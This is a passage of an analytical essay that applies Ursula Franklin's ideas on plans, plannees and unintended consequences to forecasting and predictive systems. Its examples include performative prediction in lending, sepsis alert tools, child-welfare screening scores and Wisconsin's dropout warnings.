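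Foresters in New Brunswick have been testing this since 2014. They look for places where the number of young larvae has risen past about seven to a branch, and treat those places before moths spread from them. They hope to kill enough larvae there that natural enemies and a shortage of mates will keep the population down. Johns and colleagues reported in 2019 that this seemed to be working so far, although five years in one province is a short test when the insect's cycle can take seventy. The insecticides now used also target caterpillars rather than insects in general. Foresters are still trying to control the insect from the air, but the new plan is based on how the insect responds.

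### Surprises that nobody could have expected

Franklin takes her idea of domains of ignorance, the unknowns that surface during a project, from Henry Regier, then director of the University of Toronto's Institute for Environmental Studies. She concludes that a project will have unknown effects, though nobody can say in advance what they will be. She therefore wants research to run alongside the project from the start, and thinks people should move in small, reversible steps.

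Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, describes a small crater lake in Italy that had stayed poor in nutrients for some sixteen centuries, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland and then to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which slightly altered how water drained into the lake, and the whole lake suddenly became rich in nutrients. No Roman engineer could have foreseen this, and asking the people who lived there would not have helped.

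Most of the failures that interest Franklin were easier to foresee. The sociologist Robert Merton sorted their causes into five kinds in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), and his list is more precise than her phrase about misreading context.

- **Ignorance.** The people acting do not have the knowledge they need, often because getting it would take more time and effort than they can spare.
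- **Error.** They misjudge the situation, and in particular they assume that what worked before will work again.
- **Immediate interest.** They want the intended result so badly that they do not consider any others.
- **Basic values.** They act because their beliefs require it, whatever the results. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, which taught people to work hard and live simply, and so made them rich enough to give up living simply.
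- **The prediction itself.** A public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and socialists who spread the idea helped to organise unions that prevented it.

Of Merton's causes, only ignorance can make a result truly unforeseeable, and even ignorance often doesn't. The forecast of 35 million Canadians seems to be a case of error, because its author assumed the baby boom would last another twenty years. The claim that the sewing machine would clothe the poor seems to reflect immediate interest, as do many promoters' promises about new roads. The people who sprayed DDT in 1952 were partly ignorant and partly in a hurry. Merton's last cause, now called performative prediction, matters most for forecasts about particular people.

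The distinction matters in practice because each cause needs a different remedy. Research reduces ignorance, and a forecaster who checks old predictions may learn from error. Neither will do much about interest, since the people who want the project also pay for the forecast. Franklin's remedy, consulting the plannees, works best against interest, because they have different interests from the promoters and can often say at once what the promoters would prefer not to think about.

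Holling and colleagues showed how planners can deal with gaps in their knowledge before they act. They divided their study area into 265 blocks and calculated that even a simplified model would need 28,355 variables, too many to understand, so they cut this to four per block. They then listed three things nobody knew well: how natural enemies affect budworms when budworms are scarce, how trees respond to losing needles, and how far moths fly. For each, they used what ecologists knew about similar species to set a range of possible answers, and kept those that reproduced the known history of outbreaks. This method helps planners reduce the gaps they can identify, but it does nothing about surprises like the one in the Italian lake, where nobody knew that there was a question.

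### Forecasts that succeed, and forecasts that lie

Franklin says she is interested in predictions that did not come true, so a reader cannot tell from her cases how often forecasts fail, or whether successful forecasters paid more attention to context. In 1957 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. The forecast depended on the most personal decisions of billions of people and covered a period twice as long as Calder's. Some of the errors cancelled out, which can happen when many countries are added together but not in a forecast for Canada alone.

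Technology forecasts do worse. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct overall, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. Computing's lead would be surprising if neglect of people's responses were the main problem. But Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting that something would exist, which is easier than predicting what people would do with it, as the IBM official tried to.

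The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg gives a harsher explanation for bad forecasts, that some forecasters lie. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and his colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. They found that nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and that actual costs averaged 28 per cent above the estimates. Honest mistakes should include about as many overestimates as underestimates and shrink with experience, but most of these estimates were too low, and they had not improved in seventy years.

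This pattern can also arise without lying. Suppose ten engineers make honest estimates for ten bridges, some too high and some too low, and the government builds the ones that look cheapest. It will mostly have picked underestimates, so the finished bridges will run over budget. But there is also more direct evidence of lying. Martin Wachs, another planning scholar, had earlier interviewed consultants who described reworking their figures until they justified the project the client wanted. Selection and lying probably both contribute, and better information about the plannees would not have helped much with either.

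Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also studied forecasts of use, in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). Traffic on 183 new roads was on average about 9 per cent higher than forecast, as one would expect if planners had left out some induced traffic. On 27 rail projects, the number of passengers was on average about half the forecast. There the planners had overrated the response, because they expected far more people to give up their cars than actually did. Franklin's argument covers only responses that planners miss or play down, but promoters have an equally good reason to predict responses that will not happen.

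### Putting the responses into the forecast

By the time Franklin gave her lectures, economists had been arguing about her first statement for more than a decade. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized using estimates of how people behaved under old policies to predict the effects of a new one. He argued that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so the estimates will change when the policy does.

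His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. An economist who studies those years will find that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation,

and will advise a government that wants 4 per cent unemployment to accept 4 per cent inflation. At first this works. Then workers and firms notice that inflation is now 4 per cent and build it into their wages and prices. It no longer takes anyone by surprise, so unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, and the country is left with the higher inflation. The economist's equation described the past correctly and failed because somebody acted on it.

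That is Franklin's argument in quantitative form, and economists took it seriously. Many rebuilt their models around people who look ahead and adjust to policy, so it is no longer fair, if it ever was, to say that forecasters in general assume a stable context. But this did not make their forecasts reliable, and most economists who used such models failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. The models included only the responses their makers had thought of, and typically contained little about how banks would behave in a panic.

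This suggests a change to Franklin's fifth statement. Forecasts can go wrong by leaving out responses, and the road forecasts show how serious that error can be. They can also go wrong by including the wrong responses, as with the expectation that Canadians would stop buying cars and take trains. Considering context helps only when there is evidence of what the people or insects concerned actually do.

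### Franklin's own forecasts

Franklin had little doubt that some of what she said would fail the test of time, so it is fair to check her forecasts. Her most exact one was about radar detectors, and manufacturers did produce the warning device she expected. She got this right by tracing how each response would lead to the next, as she recommends.

Franklin was less exact about the new enemies she expected the arms industry to find. American military spending fell in the 1990s but rose steeply after the attacks of September 2001, and by 2010 it was above its 1980s level even after adjusting for inflation. But the arms industry did not invent the attackers, though it may have made use of them. Franklin had given no date and no measure, so almost any later war would have seemed to confirm her prediction.

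Her more unusual fear was that the war machine would turn inward. Between giving the lecture and publishing it, she added a passage on the "war on drugs", which seemed to her to have broken out within months. It had begun earlier, as Richard Nixon had called drug abuse America's "public enemy number one" in 1971. But her forecast has held up rather well. From 1990 Congress allowed the American military to give surplus equipment to police forces for use against drugs, and it later extended the scheme to other police work. Small-town police forces ended up with armoured vehicles built for Iraq.

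Franklin's remaining forecast was that people would soon face "a huge domain of ignorance" about how non-ionising electromagnetic radiation affects living things. This is radiation too weak to knock electrons out of atoms, and it includes radio waves and the fields around power lines. She did not say that the fields did harm, but her note refers readers to Paul Brodeur's alarming *Currents of Death* (1989), and she plainly took the worries of people under power lines seriously.

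Mobile phones have exposed billions of people to radio waves, and the World Health Organization commissioned reviews of research on the effects. Ken Karipidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 studies of cancer in people for it and concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumours. In a companion review of animal studies, Meike Mevissen and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that radio waves increased two kinds of rare tumour in male rats, although in the largest experiment the animals' whole bodies received far more radiation than a phone user's does. The human evidence should count for more, especially as brain tumours have not become noticeably more common in the decades since people began to use mobile phones.

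These reviews do not cover power lines, whose fields alternate far more slowly. In 2002 the WHO's cancer agency classed such magnetic fields as possibly carcinogenic, because children in the few homes with the strongest fields had about twice the usual rate of leukaemia. In Britain, however, the excess of leukaemia near high-voltage lines shrank from the 1960s onwards and had disappeared by the 2000s, although the lines were still there. This suggests another cause, perhaps related to who lived near them. Research has made this domain of ignorance much smaller, as Franklin hoped, and most of the findings were reassuring.

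Franklin also argued that ignoring the direct experience of people who work at screens or live under power lines throws away knowledge. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on people who say that electromagnetic fields make them ill. A review by James Rubin and colleagues (2005) covered 31 experiments with 725 such people, most of whom did not know whether the field was on. They generally could not tell, and felt just as ill when it was off. Their symptoms were real, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore them, but the participants were mistaken about the cause.

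## Predictive systems as plans

The experts who made predictions about 1984 wrote about whole countries, and lenders did not use their forecasts to refuse Canadians loans. Many organisations now forecast how individual people will behave and act on the forecasts immediately. They use predictive systems, which are software that estimates a future outcome for a person, place or thing, usually to inform a decision. The best-known example is the general-purpose credit score that the American company Fair, Isaac introduced in 1989, the year of Franklin's lectures. It estimates how likely a person is to fall behind on a debt.

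Several writers have since applied Franklin's ideas to AI. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, quotes Franklin on the purpose of maps and on the need to enforce limits to power. Crawford's description of AI as "technical and social practices" resembles Franklin's definition of technology, though she does not credit Franklin.

Meredith Whittaker has done much to bring Franklin's work to people in technology. According to Boing Boing's *Technology's "culture of compliance" must be beaten back* (2016), Whittaker was working at Google when she played the lectures while doing housework. She expected twenty-year-old predictions to be funny, but they upended her life. She later co-founded the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social impact, and now runs the encrypted messaging app Signal. In late 2023 she introduced Franklin's work to an essayist whose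 *Democracy Dies in the Techno-Dump* (Liberties, 2025), which is mostly about social media, credits Franklin with having "predicted all of this". That overstates Franklin's foresight.

In *Smart Tech Talk and AI Advice from An Accomplished Canadian Woman*, Rickwood (2025) applies Franklin's distinction between technology that makes work easier and technology that increases control over it to the efficiency that companies promise from AI. A post on A Working Library compares Franklin's idea of technology as practice with Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals". Franklin's definition is more neutral, since a practice can also leave people in charge of their own work.

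None of these passages discusses what Franklin said about plans, although that part of her lectures probably fits predictive systems best. Treating such a system as a plan, and the people it scores as plannees, therefore extends her argument in a way that neither she nor these writers did.

### A lender's score

A lender might train software on the records of its past loans to find which combinations of income, debt and employment went with failure to repay. The software can then estimate each new applicant's chance of default. This estimate is only a forecast, which a loan officer could ignore. It becomes part of a plan, in Franklin's sense of arranging beforehand, when the lender decides what will follow from it. For example, the lender might refuse anyone above 30 per cent and charge everyone else more interest the higher their estimate.

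The planners here are the lender's managers, and often an outside company that sells the same software to many lenders. They choose which outcome to predict, which facts to count and where to set the cutoff for approval. The applicants and loan officers are plannees, and the applicants rarely see any of these choices. The lender has turned the loan officers' work from holistic to prescriptive. The officers once interviewed each applicant, weighed the case and decided it, but now they type in some figures and pass on the result.

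A prediction can affect people very differently depending on who receives it. *Not preordained*, a transcript that credits Franklin with the view that the outcomes of technology depend on people's choices, contrasts two systems for cars. One warns drivers who are about to drift out of their lane, and the other tells the insurer, who adds $10 to the month's bill. Both could run on the same camera and software, but only the first gives the driver a chance to steer back.

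Franklin says that the goal of a prescriptive technology is part of its design and "not negotiable". The lender's goal is to avoid losses. An applicant can therefore dispute the lender's figure for her income, but she can't argue that she should get the loan because her street needs a bakery.

The lender leaves other things out, much as a factory's production model leaves out pollution. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, that person may lose the chance to buy a van and start a business, while the lender bears hardly any of the loss and never learns of its mistake. Its records show the loans that went bad but not the good loans it refused to make, so next year's software will reflect only the first kind of mistake.

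Franklin complains that planners assume a stable context, and the standard theory of machine learning makes almost the same assumption. It assumes that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training data, or in other words that people will go on behaving as they did. Developers know this is only roughly true, and many check for changes. But they mostly look for outside changes, such as a recession, and less often for changes their own system causes.

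Applicants were not necessarily better off before lenders used formulas. A bank manager who personally decided every loan was doing holistic work, but until Congress banned the practice in 1974, many American lenders would not give a married woman credit without her husband's signature. A formula can discriminate too, especially if it is based on loans made by people who discriminated, but a court can at least examine it. A prescribed step sometimes protects people from the habits of whoever is in charge of them, as the surgical checklist does.

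### Feedback and reciprocity

Franklin distinguishes feedback from reciprocity to explain what is missing from television. She describes a Ben Wicks cartoon in which a repairman removes a television set with a smashed screen while its owner stands by on crutches, one foot bandaged. "Next time Trudeau speaks, just turn the set off," the repairman tells him. The owner obviously had something to say to Pierre Trudeau but no way to say it.

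For Franklin, reciprocity is give and take between people. It is not designed into a system and cannot be predicted, and it may change either side's initial assumptions. Feedback is a technique for adjusting a system to improve its performance. It works within a given design and "cannot alter its thrust".

By this definition, retraining a predictive system on new data is feedback. Each year the lender adds the latest loans to its records, and its software gets better at predicting who will default. The borrowers supply the data as a room supplies a temperature to a thermostat, but nobody asks them whether the lender is predicting the right thing.

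An applicant who corrects a wrong entry in her file also only helps the system work as intended. An appeal can go further if a loan officer may overrule the score. A nurse who is between jobs can then explain why the gap in her employment does not matter, and the officer can ask questions. This is give and take, but the next nurse with such a gap will get the same low score. Borrowers have reciprocity with the lender when what they say can change the arrangement itself. They might persuade the lender to stop counting such gaps, or to use its predictions to find applicants who could manage a smaller loan instead of applicants to refuse.

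Franklin's claim that nobody can design reciprocity into a system is too strong. People set up courts, union negotiations and public hearings in advance, and these sometimes produce results that nobody expected. A more useful test is whether a response can change the system's goal.

Many systems, such as thermostats, also need only feedback, not negotiation. A lender with a million applicants could hardly talk at length with each of them, but it could meet an organisation that represents them.

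Franklin thought that without reciprocity, where people no longer share work, their ability to listen, take note and adjust wastes away from disuse. A loan officer who has spent ten years passing on the software's scores may not be much good at hearing the nurse's appeal. A lender that keeps an officer on hand to overrule the software should therefore probably let that officer decide some loans without it.

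### Predictions that change what they predict

The last cause of unexpected results that Robert Merton listed was the prediction itself, because people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) expressed this idea mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that grew from it, describes a two-step cycle in which a developer fits a model to the data and the use of the model then shifts the data.

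θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes (how often each kind of case occurs) that results from using the model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning treats D(θ) as the same for every θ, which is Franklin's stable context in mathematical form.

A stable point is a setting that retraining leaves alone. If the lender uses the model with setting θ*, collects the data that result and trains again on those data, it gets θ* back. In symbols,

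θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*),

where z is one case, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), E is the average, and "arg min" means the setting that makes this average smallest.

In the simplest case, θ is the percentage of borrowers the lender expects to default. The lender charges more interest when θ is higher, and the larger payments push some borrowers into default. Suppose the percentage who default is 10 + 0.5θ. A lender that expects no defaults charges nothing extra, and 10 per cent of its borrowers default. The lender then retrains its model every year.

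1. It predicts 10 per cent and raises its interest rate, and 15 per cent default.
2. It predicts 15 per cent and raises the rate again, and 17.5 per cent default.
3. It predicts 17.5 per cent, and 18.75 per cent default.

Each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20 per cent. At 20 per cent the forecast is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and more retraining will not change it. But only 10 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted if the lender had charged nothing extra, so the charges based on the forecast have doubled the default rate it predicts.

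A second lender might use its estimates differently. When θ rises, it gives people longer to pay, and the percentage who default is 10 − 0.5θ. Its yearly predictions go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. The two lenders have similar borrowers and both end up with perfectly accurate forecasts, but the first has three times as many defaults because of how each lender chose to act on its forecasts.

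Retraining does not always converge. If the second lender's help prevented a full point of default for every point predicted, the lender would predict 10 per cent and see no defaults, then predict none, withdraw the help and see 10 per cent again, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and the data do not shift too strongly with θ. In this example, with the usual squared-error loss, the default rate must shift by less than a point for each point of change in the forecast.

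Whether a public forecast can be accurate when people respond to it is a much older question. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that it can, as long as the response is continuous, and Herbert Simon independently showed the same for election polls. For example, a newspaper might print a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote that sways some voters. On a graph with the printed forecast along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, the curve starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 100 on the right. Unless it jumps, it must meet the line where forecast and result are equal.

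Sometimes a small change in a forecast changes the outcome abruptly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a route that is forecast to be the fastest but becomes congested because so many drivers take it. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a jam is 50 per cent or more, and otherwise all take it. At 49 per cent the road always jams, and at 50 per cent it never does, so no single figure is right.

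*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can get round even this by choosing between predictions at random. If the forecaster publishes 49 per cent on half the days and 50 per cent on the rest, the road jams on half the days, which is about the average of the forecasts. The forecasts are statistically accurate but useless to drivers. The paper concludes that accurate forecasts of this sort are always possible but often undesirable.

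### Accurate and harmful

The first lender cannot tell from its records that it caused half of its defaults. A developer who tests the model will find that the forecast default rate of 20 per cent matches the actual rate.

Pursuing accuracy can also make things worse. A forecast's error can be measured by counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0, then squaring the difference between the forecast and the result. For a hundred borrowers of the first lender, a forecast of 20 per cent gives a total error of 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2² = 16. If the lender forecasts that nobody will default, it charges nothing extra, ten people default, and the total error is 10 × 1² = 10. The mistaken forecast has the smaller error because the results vary less when fewer people default.

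That happens to favour the borrowers. But if they were more sensitive to interest, and the percentage who default were 10 + 0.9θ, the lender could forecast that 100 per cent would default. All of them would then default, and the forecast would have zero error.

No lender would want this, because it would lose money, but the example shows that a developer told only to reduce error can do so by making people easier to predict. Franklin thought people find the production model comforting because it promises predictable results. An organisation that profits from knowing what people will do next also gains financially when they are more predictable.

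Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in medicine. In *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, they proved that a hospital can harm patients by using a model to decide on treatment, even if it later finds that the model is still just as good at distinguishing patients who do well from those who do badly.

In an example with invented figures, a hospital has always given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. It trains a model to predict who will be alive in six months, then stops treating patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 per cent, to spare them a tiring treatment that seems pointless. But fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner, also respond best to radiation. The hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slower-growing ones.

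| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survival when all had radiotherapy | Survival after the hospital used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Thirty more people die, but the model improves on the usual test of discrimination. This test measures how often a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The figure rises from 0.65 to 0.81.

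A hospital that compared the forecasts with the results would notice that only 10 per cent of the first group had survived, not the predicted 40. But if it then retrained the model, the new forecast for those patients would be 10 per cent. This is another stable point, because the forecast would be correct and doctors would go on withholding the treatment that could save some of them.

The model estimated how long patients live under the usual care, but the doctors needed to know how much difference radiotherapy makes to each kind of patient. A randomised trial can show that, but more data from the same hospital may not, because the hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours after the change.

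Van Amsterdam and colleagues also argue that if a model's forecasts match the results for each group both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model is useless for decisions. If 40 per cent of a group survived before and 40 per cent survive now, the model has not changed their chances. This goes a little too far, since doctors might have spared those patients an ineffective treatment, which is a benefit even if nobody lives longer.

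Their proof shows that such harm is possible and that a hospital cannot rule it out by checking that its model still works. The proof does not establish how often the harm happens.

### Working the score

In the examples so far, the prediction changes what happens to people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* treats this as the typical case in health, where a forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but cannot change her age or how much she has smoked. Borrowers, though, can often change the facts a lender uses in its forecast. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) called this problem strategic classification. In their model, an institution announces a rule, and people then alter their data if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

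Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 600 points. An applicant can add points for $10 each without becoming any more likely to repay, perhaps by moving debts from one card to another, and the loan is worth $500 to her. Anyone who starts above 550 will then find it worthwhile to reach 600. The lender notices that more of its borrowers are defaulting and raises the requirement to 650. Now only people who start above 600 will find it worthwhile to meet the requirement, so the lender is again accepting the people it originally wanted.

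This solves the lender's problem, but an applicant who starts at 610 now has to spend $400 to get a loan that she would have got without that expense if nobody had gamed the score. The cost does not appear in the lender's accounts, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that it can fall most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged.

The lender and its applicants are in much the same contest as the police and drivers with radar detectors, except that this one also harms honest people. Franklin would probably count moving debts between cards as avoidance.

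But applicants may also raise their scores by paying off their debts, which actually makes them more likely to repay. A lender that can distinguish real improvements like this from changes that only raise the score will reward only the real improvements, and the plan will have done some good.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* also discusses algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling people what small change would reverse a decision about them. A refused loan applicant is better off knowing that she would have been approved with $2,000 less debt. But in Franklin's terms this is still feedback, and the applicant is the one who has to adjust.

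### Responses outside the equation

The basic version of performative prediction assumes that the same settings always produce the same response. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the response also depend on what happened earlier, so that borrowers who paid too much interest for years might take years to recover.

Even so, somebody has already decided what counts as an outcome and which errors to penalise. When the lender retrains, it changes only θ. Reciprocity could also change the loss ℓ, the outcome the lender records, or the decision to use a model at all.

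Franklin's plannees may also do things that the data don't record. Borrowers can start a credit union, campaign for a legal limit on interest or agree to stop paying together. In the process, their goal may change from getting a loan to getting rid of the lender. The residents of Trenton, Ohio, made a similar change when they went from appealing under the town's zoning rules to voting for new ones.

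The equations improve on Franklin's broad idea of context in one way, because the first lender could estimate the 0.5 in its formula beforehand by charging randomly chosen borrowers different rates and counting the defaults.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another review of the field, offers developers a grid for rating a system by how strongly it is likely to change its surroundings and how serious the changes would be. Software that recommends songs might change many people's tastes and do little harm, while software that advises judges on bail might affect far fewer people, but some of them would lose their jobs while in jail. The grid encourages developers to consider these effects in advance, which Franklin thought planners neglected to do. But if developers fill it in alone, the plannees have no say in what counts as serious.

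This kind of measurement is worthwhile because most people respond in fairly regular ways most of the time, but the results may not last. Once borrowers read that the lender's own interest rates cause half of its defaults, they have a new reason to organise and the regulator has a reason to step in, so the figure of 0.5 may no longer hold.

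## What happened when predictive systems were put to use

The lenders and the hospital in the last few examples are imaginary, but researchers have studied real systems that forecast storms, infections, child abuse, school dropout, personal income and crime. If Franklin is right about why plans go wrong, predictions should be worst where people or nature respond to them and their makers did not allow for that response, and best where nothing responds, as with the planets.

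### Hurricanes and the people who leave

Forecasting a hurricane does not change its path, and hurricane forecasts have improved quickly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well.

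DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather, which works because air and water still obey the same physics. Franklin accused planners of assuming a stable context, and for storms that assumption is nearly true.

From 1962 to 1983 the American government's Project Stormfury seeded several hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken their winds. Some did weaken, but researchers eventually found that unseeded hurricanes go through the same changes. The planners had mistaken ordinary behaviour for a response, and Franklin was interested in the reverse error.

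People in a storm's path respond to forecasts. In September 2005, as Hurricane Rita headed for Texas, officials ordered residents out of the low-lying areas around Houston and Galveston. An estimated 2.5 to 3.7 million people left. Many of them were under no order but left because Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans less than four weeks earlier. Cars ran out of fuel in huge traffic jams, and a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire, killing 23 of them. The storm turned east and missed Houston, but more than a hundred people died in Texas, most of them because of the evacuation.

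When Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, Houston's mayor cited the deadly evacuation before Hurricane Rita and advised people to stay. Harvey's rain then flooded the city, and people still argue about whether he was right. A more accurate forecast of Rita's path would have spared Houston that evacuation, but officials also needed to predict how drivers would behave, which weather models don't do.

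### Two alarms for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and early antibiotics help, so many hospitals run software that scores patients' records and warns staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis. The score can affect how the patient does only through what doctors and nurses do in response.

Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, made one of the most widely used of these tools. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, it caught a third of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. Epic had reported that the tool ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. Wong's team found that it did so 63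 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports results that suggest why. The tool scored 87 per cent on this kind of test with data from the whole hospital stay, 63 per cent with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already worried. The records it learned from were full of people's responses to the disease, which its developers had not separated from the disease itself.

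Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found that it scored 82 to 92 per cent but produced many alerts, few of them correct. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed that the result depends on how one counts. The usual test takes the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began, although a nurse sees the scores one at a time and cannot know which will be the highest. The second version scored 86 per cent on that test. When they counted every score separately, it scored 62 per cent, and only 4 per cent of its warnings were right.

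The evidence is much better for TREWS, a rival tool from Johns Hopkins University. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it in five hospitals and more than 590,000 patient visits. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of nearly a fifth.

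Some later articles call this study a trial, but nobody randomised which alerts staff would confirm. A nurse with too many patients may be late with both the alert and the antibiotics, and a patient with odd symptoms may be harder both to diagnose and to save. Adams and colleagues also compared quick and slow responses to the same software, so their result is better evidence for acting promptly than for having TREWS. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand that gives firmer support for alerts of this type. In that trial, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an alert, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care.

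Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to develop TREWS from the beginning, and *When the algorithm passes the test* gives this as a probable major reason for its better record. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of Epic's alerts in 2023. The two tools differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them, so the nurses' involvement cannot be credited with the whole difference in their records. Still, developers who ask the people who must respond to an alarm what would make them respond are doing what Franklin wanted planners to do, even if the patients had no say.

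The sepsis tool TREWS suggests that forecasts about living things can succeed when the design includes the staff's response. This counts against Franklin in one respect, since people sometimes read her as saying that such forecasts are bound to fail.

### Screeners who overruled the score

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect deserve an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each call from 1 to 20, using public records on welfare, criminal justice and health. If the score for the risk that the county will remove a child from home reaches 18, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

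For some time, a software fault corrupted the scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county made the fault public, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017.

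Staff took the software's scores into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, but they chose different calls. Among calls with a correct score high enough for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

But the screeners also used their own judgment. Among calls that showed a middle score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose scores were too low because of the fault, and only about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The screeners had evidently noticed something in the call or the files that the score did not reflect.

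Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff corrected inflated scores below the top range. This caution is understandable, because a child may die if staff miss a case, while an unnecessary investigation frightens a family, but it means that human review protected children better than it protected wrongly suspected parents.

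The study examined past decisions and did not vary the conditions to test why the screeners did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still open the original records and had learned the job before the score was introduced. It is unknown whether screeners hired later would do as well, and Franklin's remark that unused abilities waste away gives some reason to doubt it.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the software alone in one American county would have produced a 20-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9 points. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report that, in a randomised trial in another American county, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when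 screeners could see a score. In both places the best results came from staff who used the forecast but sometimes ignored it. In her account of failed plans, Franklin says little about people who help a plan succeed by departing from it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

About nine in ten high-school students in Wisconsin graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94 per cent for white students and 75 per cent for Black students. In 2012 the state's education department launched a warning system meant to narrow such gaps. Each year its software used more than 40 facts about every middle-school pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating on time. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk, and counsellors could use the labels to decide whom to help first.

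When a warning of this kind works, the pupil gets help and graduates, so the prediction turns out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* uses such systems as an example of an institution wanting its forecast to change the outcome.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. The labels sorted pupils fairly well, although most high-risk pupils graduated on time.

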